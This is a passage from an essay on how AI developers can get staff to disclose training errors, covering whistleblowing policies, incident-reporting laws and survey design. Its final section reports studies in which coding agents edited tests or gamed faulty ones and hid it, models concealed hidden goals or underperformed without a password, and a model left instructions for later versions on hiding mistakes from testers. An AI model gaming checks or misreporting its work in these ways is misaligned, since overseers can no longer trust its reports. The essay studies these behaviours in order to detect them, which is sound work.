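| Meta | Only a code of conduct and a harassment policy | For AI risks (planned): a governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk | For AI risks (planned): yes |
| xAI | No | Managers, human resources or lawyers | Yes, but with no specified technical protection |

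The institute found no published policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics directs staff to a compliance officer, and the French developer Mistral says it has a formal policy but has not published it.

Anthropic's whistleblowing policy covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. A person who reports anonymously through an outside firm's website gets a password to log in later and answer questions. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry, pointed out that the policy is explicitly not a complete one, because Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published.

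Anthropic has described two further channels for staff, an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The engineer whose data filter may have been off for two days would have to decide whether she had seen an emergency, a possible improvement or a breach of policy, and she might reasonably conclude that it was none of these.

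OpenAI's policy is broader. It explicitly covers breaches of the law and of the company's safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. But when the Future of Life Institute asked which concerns the policy explicitly covered, OpenAI did not select misleading statements to regulators, evaluators or the public about AI capabilities. The policy might therefore not explicitly cover an employee's concern that the company had given an evaluator a wrong answer, though she could perhaps report it under another heading.

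The companies also differ in whom they protect. OpenAI's answer listed current employees, contractors, research collaborators, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower as protected, but not former employees. Google and Meta received full marks from the institute for the range of people they protect. Neither Anthropic nor Meta received marks for a separate route for complaints about senior executives. Meta's planned process would send every report on AI risks to the Chief AI Officer, among others.

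In the winter 2025 survey, OpenAI had no deadlines for responding to reports. By 2026, it promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30. In the meantime, California had begun requiring monthly updates on certain anonymous reports, which may explain the change.

The institute rated the policies on 29 points. The average scores out of 10 were 5.7 for Anthropic, 5.6 for Google, 5.4 for OpenAI, 4.7 for Meta and 1.0 for xAI. The small differences between the first three mean little. The institute gives a zero on any point it has no information about, so a good but secret policy scores the same as no policy. The ratings also cover only what companies have written down, so a company can score well even if its employees are afraid to use the policy.

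All nine developers scored zero for measuring how well their channels work. None of them publishes how many reports it receives, how many are anonymous or what happens to them, although Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish annual statistics on whistleblowing. Without such figures, an engineer can't learn whether people who used the channel before got an answer, though the figures wouldn't show how many errors occur.

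### Does any developer ask?

The index doesn't describe any developer that regularly asks its staff about incidents. All the channels it covers rely on someone coming forward. This is fairly weak evidence that nobody asks, because the institute doesn't score the practice or ask about it in its whistleblowing questions. Managers may well ask about errors in team meetings without telling outsiders.

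The institute's notes on best practice call for at least one anonymised survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It reports no such survey at any of the nine companies. Such a survey would measure willingness to report, not what people had seen, so a company could reach 90% and still never hear about an error that only one frightened engineer had noticed.

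The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily, cites yearly reminders to workers about the whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. A reminder helps people who don't know that the channel exists, but it makes staying silent no harder, much like the emails that Weingart's junior doctors could ignore.

### What starts each deadline

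As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). California passed SB 53 that September. New York's RAISE Act followed, but its reporting duty does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | First report due | What starts the clock |
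|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident, or discovers the imminent risk |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No fixed starting point |
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that signed it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement |
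| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, according to the governor's summary |

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, a signatory of the EU code must also update the authorities every four weeks until it resolves the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the records for at least five years.

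The wording of a reporting law affects how long a company can remain unsure about an incident before the deadline starts to run. Under the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred, so a credible warning from an engineer could start the clock. According to the governor's announcement, the amended act counts from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If that wording means what it appears to, a company could investigate the warning first, and a slow investigation would postpone the deadline. But the announcement is only a summary and doesn't settle how a court would read the act.

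These duties cover far fewer events than a safety team would want to hear about. SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents", which are broadly deaths or injuries from stolen or tampered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU rules cover serious harm to people, property, the environment or fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches. A data filter that was off for two days would almost certainly not count under any of these rules, and a grader that saw a model's chain of thought probably wouldn't either.

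Company policies don't always fill the gap. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify an outside authority if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. Google aims to share relevant information with governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

### What the law gives a whistleblower

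SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. The developer must give her monthly updates on its investigation and response, and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. The act also bans retaliation against covered employees who take the same kinds of concern to the authorities. The institute lists matching provisions in Illinois's SB 315.

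SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains training runs may not qualify, even though she is more likely than a risk manager to notice that a filter is off. California's general whistleblower law might still protect her if she reports a suspected violation of another rule.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. The office can send questions through the tool without learning who made the report. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Like SB 53, the tool covers suspected breaches of the law, not mistakes in general.

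### Why a company might prefer not to ask

Asking staff about errors can create a legal duty if a reporting deadline starts when the company discovers an incident, whereas a company that never discovers the incident can't miss the deadline. Asking also creates records, and the other side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant internal documents. A form on which an engineer wrote that she had doubts about a model could later be used in court to show that the company knew.

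The company's choice resembles the engineer's in the opening section's model. Suppose an incident has happened and asking staff would certainly reveal it. Reporting and investigating it would cost the company 5, in invented units. If the company doesn't ask, the incident has a 10% chance of surfacing anyway, at a cost of 20.

| Situation | Cost of asking | Expected cost of not asking |
|---|---|---|
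| Reporting duty only | 5 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Extra penalty of 40 for failing to look | 5 | 0.1 × (20 + 40) = 6 |
| No extra penalty, but early repair saves 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 2 |

If the company has only a duty to report, it saves 3 by not asking. A large enough penalty for not looking makes asking the better choice, just as a penalty for lying can make an employee disclose when asked. The value of fixing a problem early can have the same effect. A developer that expects the same fault to damage its next training run has a good reason to ask, regardless of what the law requires.

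Wei and Heim describe a closely related problem for regulators, who may want incident reports both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies accountable for harm. If companies report voluntarily to a body that can fine them, regulators will not learn from mistakes that companies leave unreported for fear of fines. Drawing on nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely pursue both goals, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. A company could create the same conflict for its staff by sending safety questions and disciplinary questions from the same office.

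There is no public evidence that an AI developer has decided not to question its staff for legal reasons. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can choose to look for problems even though it may have to report them. The incentive not to ask is also weaker for small errors, because few of them trigger a reporting duty. For small errors, the larger worry is creating a record that could be obtained in a lawsuit.

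Company lawyers can reduce that worry by asking the questions themselves. American law often protects what employees tell a company's lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, though it doesn't protect the underlying facts. But the answers may then stay with the lawyers instead of reaching the people who need them, the engineers who run the next training job.

### How far the law counters the incentive

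Some duties to monitor incidents already exist. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories of the EU code must also monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other outsiders clear ways to report incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify critical safety incidents. None of these rules specifically requires a company to question its employees, so a developer could probably comply with automatic monitoring and a channel for unprompted reports.

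Penalties for wilful ignorance are less clear. SB 53 doesn't define discovery or mention wilful ignorance. American courts sometimes treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, but this hasn't been tested for SB 53's deadline. The act's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that trains frontier models. The EU can impose larger fines, up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so for negligent breaches of the AI Act as well as intentional ones. A company that failed to track incidents could therefore be fined even if it sincerely knew of none.

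Not asking employees about incidents may also protect a company less than its managers hope, because courts often attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work. If an engineer noticed a critical incident in March and her manager first heard of it in June, a regulator could argue that the company had discovered it in March. On that reading, asking the engineer in April would have shortened the company's delay in reporting the incident.

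The law gives developers little protection for disclosing incidents promptly. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records act, so a competitor or journalist can't get them through a records request. The exemption reduces embarrassment but doesn't waive penalties or prevent lawsuits. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives developers anything like the FAA's waiver for pilots who report promptly.

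### What insiders say about trust

AIWI interviewed current and former employees of frontier AI companies before launching a campaign in July 2025 for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies and results. It concluded that many employees don't know, understand or trust their employer's whistleblowing system. One interviewee felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Another expected subtle consequences for using it, though not dismissal.

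In a company where few people use the reporting channel, an employee who asks a manager where to find the form suggests that they have something to report. If the manager explains the channel to everyone, employees don't have to ask.

These interviews are useful for finding out what can go wrong, but they can't show how common distrust is. When it announced the campaign, AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed or how it had found them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing organisation probably distrust their employers more than average, and AIWI was gathering support for a campaign. An Anthropic employee has publicly given a more positive account, though one volunteer is no more representative than AIWI's interviewees. The employee had to search a list of internal links to find the reporting policy, but thought that colleagues raised safety concerns openly and that the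 company took them seriously.

AIWI has since opened an anonymous survey that could provide better evidence. According to AIWI, any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The questions cover which concerns people might raise, what stops them and how companies handle concerns. The survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension, and nobody has to name their employer. Coventry University's ethics board approved it. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

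AIWI has to confirm that survey respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It uses "verified entry points" linked to how it recruits people, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises not to collect metadata, but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. AIWI may mean that it collects nothing that identifies a person, but a cautious employee could notice the contradiction and decide not to respond. Respondents will be self-selected, so the results will be better for identifying barriers than for estimating what share of staff face them.

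The way a company investigates leaks can also affect whether employees trust its formal reporting channels. AIWI's collection of cases from public sources includes a report that OpenAI's security team gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal messages, emails and documents, then used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information. AIWI did not contact the companies to check its cases. A company can investigate leaks to the press and still protect internal reports, but an engineer deciding whether to trust an anonymous form may not make that distinction.

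Meta's treatment of a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, could have a similar effect. According to the Future of Life Institute, an arbitration ruling bars her from promoting her memoir about the company or disparaging it, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Her case did not involve an AI training error, but the institute concludes that enforcing such agreements undermines Meta's reasonably good written policy.

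### Accusing the employer and admitting a mistake

Whistleblowing laws and policies mainly serve people who accuse others. Of the six named insiders in AIWI's collection, none came forward chiefly to admit a mistake of their own. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked about $2 million in equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and Frances Haugen disclosed documents about harm from Facebook's products. AIWI found that all six had first tried to raise their concerns internally, and that some change at the company followed in every case. It chose 22 cases from more than 70 it reviewed, so the collection doesn't show how often speaking up succeeds.

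The engineer who left the data filter off is in a different position. A ban on retaliation would stop her company from punishing her for the report, but not necessarily for the error. Many policies also protect people whose good-faith reports turn out to be wrong, but her mistake was in the work that the report describes.

Anonymity also protects her less than it protects someone who accuses an executive, because few people could have changed the filter, while hundreds of colleagues may have been in a position to make the accusation. The password from a system like Anthropic's could later prove that she made the report, somewhat like a pilot's receipt from NASA, but no published policy promises her leniency for reporting.

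It also matters who receives the report. Whistleblowing policies send reports to lawyers, compliance staff or senior officers because the accused may be the reporter's manager. With a configuration error, the person in charge of the run usually needs to know first, while the affected part is still easy to repeat. An engineer who reports the error to the legal department may start a formal inquiry into something that could have been fixed in an afternoon. She may also feel that the word "whistleblower" does not apply to her.

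Some errors belong in both kinds of channel. If the engineer tells her manager about an error and he asks her to keep quiet because an evaluator is about to review the model, she has his request to report too. She then needs anonymity and legal protection, which would have been of little use to her before he asked, but anonymity is harder to get because he already knows she noticed the error.

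## Designing questions and channels for an AI developer

An AI developer that wants its staff to disclose errors has to decide who will ask, whom they will ask, about which events and how often. It also has to decide what protection to offer and what to do when someone admits an error. Nobody appears to have tested these choices on the staff of an AI company. The table lists the options that seem most likely to help or hurt disclosure, with the evidence for each.

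| Choice | Should raise self-reporting | Should lower it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to ask | Each person who worked on the run | One spokesperson, or the team as a group | Mostly inference, plus hospital comparisons |
| Which events | A named event with a stated threshold | "Any problems?" | Experiments in other settings |
| How often | After each major run | Once a year, or every day for years | Inference, plus research on pilots' memory |
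| Who asks | Someone with no say in evaluations | The manager who writes them | Inference; no study varied this alone |
| What protection | Garbling for counts, confidentiality and immunity for details | A vague promise, or none | An experiment for garbling, otherwise inference |
| After a "yes" | A repair and a reply to the reporter | Punishment, or no response | Inference from staff complaints |

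### Whom to ask, and about which events

Suppose a developer suspects that a grader could read the model's chain of thought during a training run. The person in charge of the run is the obvious one to ask, but may never have looked at the grader's code. The engineers who wrote the grader know what input it was supposed to receive, people who read transcripts may have noticed odd scores, and a contractor may have built some of the tasks. Wei and Heim describe a similar problem with pesticides. American authorities hear about harm from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, because it is spread too widely for any one group to see it all.

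The developer should ask each of these people by name. When a message goes to the whole team, everyone can assume that somebody else will answer. Hospital administrators suspected their staff of making the same assumption about incident reports.

A weak question would be "Did you have any problems with the March run?" An engineer who knows that the grader saw the reasoning in 1% of attempts could sincerely say no, because the run finished on time and the model works. A better question is:

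> Between 3 and 28 March, did any grader on this run receive any of the model's chain of thought, even in a few attempts or with no visible effect? Please answer yes, no or don't know, and say what you checked.

This wording makes clear that even small, apparently harmless exposures count, so the engineer doesn't have to judge whether 1% is a problem. The "don't know" option matters because many people working on the run won't know, and a yes-or-no form would record them all as "no". Asking what she checked shows whether she answered "no" because she read the grader's inputs or because she had never heard of a fault. If the developer has already found an exposure in the logs, it can ask how many attempts were affected, since questions that presumed a problem drew more disclosures in the negotiation experiments. Without such evidence, the neutral version is less likely to produce false admissions.

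Vague definitions also help people who don't want to answer. Wei and Heim describe how American car manufacturers responded when the road safety regulator was unclear about which defect documents they had to hand over. Some denied that there were defects or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the same problem the regulator had identified. Loopholes can have the same effect. Some American states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. Most engineers are probably less calculating than these companies, which were protecting themselves from regulators, but a vague question makes it easier for either to avoid answering.

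The question should also cover near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A form limited to harmful incidents would have missed most of them. A low reporting threshold also brings in many trivial reports, so it makes sense to set one only for a few kinds of event that the developer cares about and has the staff to investigate.

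### How often, and who asks

Engineers who are asked about errors only once a year would have to remember work from many months earlier. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases. If one developer releases models at that pace, an annual question would cover the work behind about three models. Asking every day would avoid the memory problem but would soon become tedious. Asking at the end of each major training run seems a reasonable compromise, because people still remember the details and the developer can still repeat part of the training before release.

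Outside auditors face a similar choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. It also recommends that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold. The same rule would suit an engineer's "no" to a question about a grader. Her answer applies only to the code she checked, so if a colleague rewrites the grader the following week, the developer needs to ask again.

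The manager who ran the training knows the most about it and can ask the best follow-up questions. She also writes the engineer's evaluation, so admitting an error to her is riskier than admitting it to almost anyone else. A peer from another team could ask instead, as in the Boston hospital where junior doctors described many events that the incident system had missed. So could an internal audit team, which checks a company's controls and reports to its board. Gomez and colleagues list staff interviews and incident records among the sources such a team could use. In-house auditors pose less of a security risk than outsiders but may be less independent, and one compromise is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This proposal is untested, and staff might not see an in-house auditor as independent.

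People need a reason to take part in a reporting system, even when the recipient is independent. The American railways copied NASA's aviation reporting system and had NASA run it, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in designing the aviation system, and it runs another reporting programme with labour unions, which hardly exist in AI. An AI developer could at least let the engineers who will answer the questions help write them.

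### What to promise, and what to do after a "yes"

The right protection depends on what the developer wants to learn. Garbling the answers works if it only needs a count. To repair a run, it needs details from an engineer it can question, so it should offer that engineer confidentiality, and immunity in case their manager works out who spoke.

A developer could adopt an immunity rule modelled on the FAA's, under which an error would not affect a person's pay, evaluation or job if they disclosed it within ten days of noticing it and did not cause it deliberately. The developer would also have to decide whether the rule covers people who disclose only when asked. If it doesn't, an engineer who missed the ten days has more to lose from an honest answer and is more likely to lie. If it does, some people may wait to be asked instead of coming forward. Covering them seems better, because a late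 disclosure is still far more useful than a denial, and regular questions limit how long anyone can wait.

No company can promise complete protection, since a court may demand its records. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from discovery in lawsuits. The survey measured only stated intentions, but it suggests that some people will still worry if the promise covers only discipline by the company. The developer should tell staff about this limit before they answer.

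When someone answers "yes" to a question about errors, whoever receives the report should first ask which run it concerns, how the reporter knows and who else could confirm it. They should secure the logs before anyone deletes them and use them to check the admission, because people misremember. A team that can repair the run needs the facts the same day, as do the lawyers if the event might trigger a legal reporting deadline. Neither group needs the reporter's name at that stage.

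The engineer should then hear what came of her report, even if an investigation finds no fault. If the team tells her that the grader had seen the reasoning in 1% of attempts and that they have fixed it, she knows the disclosure was worth making. Hospital staff often said that nothing improved after they reported, though nobody has measured how many more reports a reply would bring in.

### A survey of 800 staff

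Suppose a developer surveys all 800 of its staff, and 40 of them know of a run in which a grader could read the chain of thought. The survey uses hard garbling, with a 20% chance that the computer records each "no" as "yes". If everyone answers truthfully, the records contain the 40 genuine "yes" answers and about 152 false ones, from 20% of the 760 people who said "no". The total is about 192, or 24% of staff.

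The developer can calculate the true share with the formula from the garment study: (0.24 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.05, or 5%. Of the 192 recorded "yes" answers, 40 (about 21%) are genuine.

The estimate varies because the computer won't switch exactly 152 answers every time. The standard deviation of the number switched is √(760 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 11. Dividing by 640 (800 × 0.8) gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The developer's 95% interval would run from about 1.6% to 8.4%, or 13 to 67 people.

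Garbling answers by random switching adds a lot of noise for a company that has asked every employee. If the company asked directly and 39% of the 40 people who should say "yes" lied, as in Schweitzer and Croson's experiment, it would record about 24 "yes" answers and estimate 3%, which is 2 points too low. Random switching would typically be wrong by nearly as much, even if it made everybody honest. Choosing exactly 160 of the 800 people in advance for an automatic "yes" would cut the standard error to about 0.4 points, but it would protect employees less if the records leaked.

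The 5% is a share of people, not of runs, so the 40 might all know about the same grader or about a dozen different ones. But the developer can still use the figure to estimate how much its ordinary channel misses. If only 8 people have used that channel to report such an exposure, around 32 others know of one and haven't reported it.

The survey doesn't identify which run to fix, and questioning all 192 people with a recorded "yes" would undo their protection. The last page of the survey should invite anyone who knows which run was affected to use a separate confidential channel, with the immunity rule printed beside the invitation. Staff who accept choose to give up deniability in return for a different protection. The developer can repeat the survey six months later to see whether the share of staff who know of an unreported exposure has fallen.

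The survey should also include a question whose true answer is certainly "no", to check for false admissions.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A developer with both volunteered reports and a log search can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents neither found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations: they mark some fish, release them and check how many of the next catch are marked.

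Suppose staff volunteer reports of 12 incidents in a year, a log search finds 20, and 6 appear in both lists. The developer then knows of 26 incidents in all. The search found half of the 12 incidents that staff reported. If it also finds half of those that staff don't report, its 20 are half of the total, so the total is 12 × 20 / 6 = 40 and about 14 incidents remain undiscovered.

For example, the junior doctors reported 89 adverse events by email, the record review identified 85, and 41 were in both. This gives an estimated total of about 185 events, compared with the 133 that the two methods found together.

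The calculation assumes that the search is equally good at finding reported and unreported incidents. This is often untrue, because staff and the search can both easily detect a grader that crashes a run, but may both miss one that shifts scores by 1%. In the invented example below, the developer has 80 incidents but sees the same three numbers as before.

| | Incidents | Volunteered | Found in logs | In both |
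|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to notice | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Hard to notice | 70 | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 80 | 12 | 20 | 6 |

The estimate is still 40, half the true number. The search found half of the reported incidents because so many of them were easy to notice, but it found far fewer of the rest. Calculating separately for easy and hard incidents would help here, since the estimates would be 5 × 10 / 5 = 10 and 7 × 10 / 1 = 70. In practice, nobody knows how hard an incident was to notice, and an estimate based on an overlap of one incident is close to a guess.

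The estimate can also be too high if staff don't report incidents they expect the logs to catch, because this shrinks the overlap. Even without such biases, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in an overlap of only 6. An overlap of 4 would have given an estimate of 60, and an overlap of 8 would have given 30. A developer should probably treat 40 as a sign that it has missed a substantial number of incidents, and should not report it to the board as a measurement. The calculation does not cover incidents that leave no trace in the logs and that no employee noticed.

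### How staff questionnaires fail

The most likely failure is that engineers answer "no" out of habit, as doctors might when they hear the same question every morning. Requiring engineers to write a sentence about what they checked makes a thoughtless answer harder to give, though they can copy that sentence from the last form. Comparing the forms with the logs is a stronger test. If a search finds an exposure on a run where all nine engineers answered "no", the developer should find out whether they had looked for one.

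People in small teams can be identified even when a survey is anonymous. If three engineers had access to the grader and the survey shows one "yes" from their team, outsiders can't tell who gave it, but the two who answered "no" can. Garbling the answers would leave them less certain, but it would also make the team's result almost useless, since the standard error would be about 16 percentage points even for a team of ten. The developer could combine teams into groups of a few dozen people, though it then wouldn't know where in the group the problem lies. For a team of three, offering confidentiality and immunity is more honest than promising anonymity the survey can't provide.

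Managers can distort a questionnaire's results if their bosses judge them by the number of reports. A manager will find reasons to call an exposure a configuration detail if each reported incident lowers their bonus, and can split one incident into five if each report raises it. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports for fear of damaging their own reputations, and a manager has the same motive. A better measure is the share of log-detected incidents that staff had also volunteered, which was 6 out of 20, or 30%, in the example above. A manager can't raise this share by discouraging reports, as long as someone else runs the log search.

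Punishing someone after promising immunity probably does the most damage. In the opening section's model, an engineer who is asked about an error discloses it if her expected loss from doing so is less than 4. Suppose immunity lowers that loss to 1, but she has heard of a colleague who reported an error and lost his job. If she now sees a 10% chance of the same happening to her, and counts losing her job as a loss of 50, her expected loss rises from 1 to 6, and she lies. These numbers are invented, but they show why a promise that the company keeps nine times out of ten may have no effect. Reports of near misses in American aviation collapsed when the law began to allow their use against pilots.

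The punishment can be informal. A manager who learns of the error may leave the engineer off the next important run, perhaps without realising that the error influenced the decision. The team that receives confidential reports could check a year later whether people who used the channel have had worse evaluations or fewer promotions than their colleagues. At most companies, too few people would have used the channel for the comparison to prove anything, but a pattern would be worth investigating.

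### When an AI agent made the error

None of these measures works if staff don't know about the error, and this may be increasingly common because AI agents write and run much of the code. An engineer who approved an agent's changes to a grader can truthfully say she knows of no fault. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures its existing tests had missed. It paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after adding monitoring and giving users a better view of what the model was doing.

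The developer could also ask the agent, though research on what agents disclose unprompted is not encouraging. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small tasks that no honest solution could complete, because one of each task's five tests contradicted its written specification. For example, a palindrome checker was supposed to ignore punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

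Two Claude models never cheated, and pointed out the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. The other five models rewrote their solutions to satisfy the faulty test, or edited the test, in 467 of 600 attempts. In 97% of those 467, the agent recognised the conflict in its written reasoning. The table shows what the agent then told the user.

| Model | Times it cheated, out of 120 | Explained the conflict clearly | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
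|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 18% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 29% | 17% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 36% | 19% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 84% | 0% |
| All five | 467 | 30% | 34% |

Many of the remaining reports disclosed the problem in language that few readers would understand. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a temperature converter that turned 100°C into 210°F instead of 212°F, and reported that it preserved the tests' "explicit 100°C calibration expectation". Ozer and Nti designed this part of the analysis after reading the transcripts, and two language models did the coding with no human check, so the percentages are approximate. But the differences between models are too large for these limitations to explain, so a developer can't assume a new model will disclose as much as the last one.

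*BAITBENCH* (2026) found a similar pattern in machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. In 681 runs where an agent had taken the shortcut, 43% of agents identified it and presented it as a successful strategy. Only about 17% explicitly questioned whether it was valid.

Clear instructions worked much better than relying on the agents to volunteer. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification takes priority over a conflicting test, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and 279 reports mentioned the conflict. The new wording settled the priority, asked for an explanation and gave permission to fail, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Such instructions also depend on somebody having foreseen the conflict, and the errors that worry a developer most are often ones that nobody foresaw.

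Asking an agent beforehand how it would behave seems of little use. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the dishonest option in none of 200 hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated on 86% of the impossible tasks. A warning that a human auditor would review every change cut Kimi K3's cheating from 57 of 60 attempts to 26, but made no clear difference to DeepSeek or Qwen.

Asking a model afterwards is closer to the direct questions that people get. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested ways of getting honest answers from Anthropic models in five situations where they often stated falsehoods. Three involved models trained to lie or conceal something, and the other two involved an ordinary Claude model under pressure. On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time. Further training on examples of honest answers to unrelated questions raised this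 to 52%, and prompts encouraging honesty raised it to 65%.

About a third of the answers were still dishonest. The results were worst for a model trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, the case that most resembles a concealed error. It was honest 36% of the time after the extra training and 10% with prompting alone. Wang and colleagues couldn't be sure how much this model knew about its goal, so some of the apparent lies may have been ignorance. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

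OpenAI tried a different approach in 2025. It trained a version of GPT-5 to write a confession after its answer, listing where it had broken its instructions, and rewarded the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault did not lower the answer's score. The model often confessed to faults that its answer had hidden, though not always, and training improved its honesty only modestly. The arrangement resembles immunity, but an employee offered immunity weighs the promise against what she fears, while the reward makes honest confessions more likely in situations like those in training. The developer would have to test whether that carries over to a new kind of error.

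Agents can also confess to errors they didn't make. One of the models in the study by Wang and colleagues solved maths problems badly unless its instructions contained a password. When the researchers had it continue its own conversations, it confessed to errors in 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its correct ones. At those rates, a model that got 100 of 1,000 solutions wrong would confess to 77 real errors and 360 imaginary ones.

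Asking again may make this worse. Ozer and Nti had seven models choose between small payments now and larger ones later, a standard measure of impatience. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it was under pressure made it 2.8 times as impatient. When the same sentence followed the model's earlier answers and came with a request to answer the same questions honestly, the model became 12.6 times as impatient. The researchers think the models took the repetition as a request for a different answer. If a manager asks an agent again whether it is sure about the grader and it then confesses, the repetition alone may have produced the confession.

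Questioning a model in a fresh conversation may avoid some of these problems. Wang and colleagues generally got better results when they quoted a transcript to the model and asked whether it contained falsehoods than when they asked a follow-up question in the original conversation. Given one lie and one truthful statement, an unmodified model rated the lie as more suspect about 82% of the time, and the best version did so 88% of the time. OpenAI similarly uses AI systems to review millions of conversations and has them quote the evidence for each problem they find. Unlike a bare confession, a quotation gives a person something to check against the record.

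The record can also be unreliable. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* was published in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. In one, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions during training for later versions of itself on how to conceal mistakes from testers. An agent that has read such instructions can't be relied on to say what an earlier agent did, so the logs need to be kept where agents can't edit them.

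Staff can still help with errors that agents made if the developer asks about things they know. Even if an engineer never read an agent's code and so can't tell whether it exposed the chain of thought, she can say which of the agent's changes to the grader nobody reviewed line by line, and those are the changes to search first.
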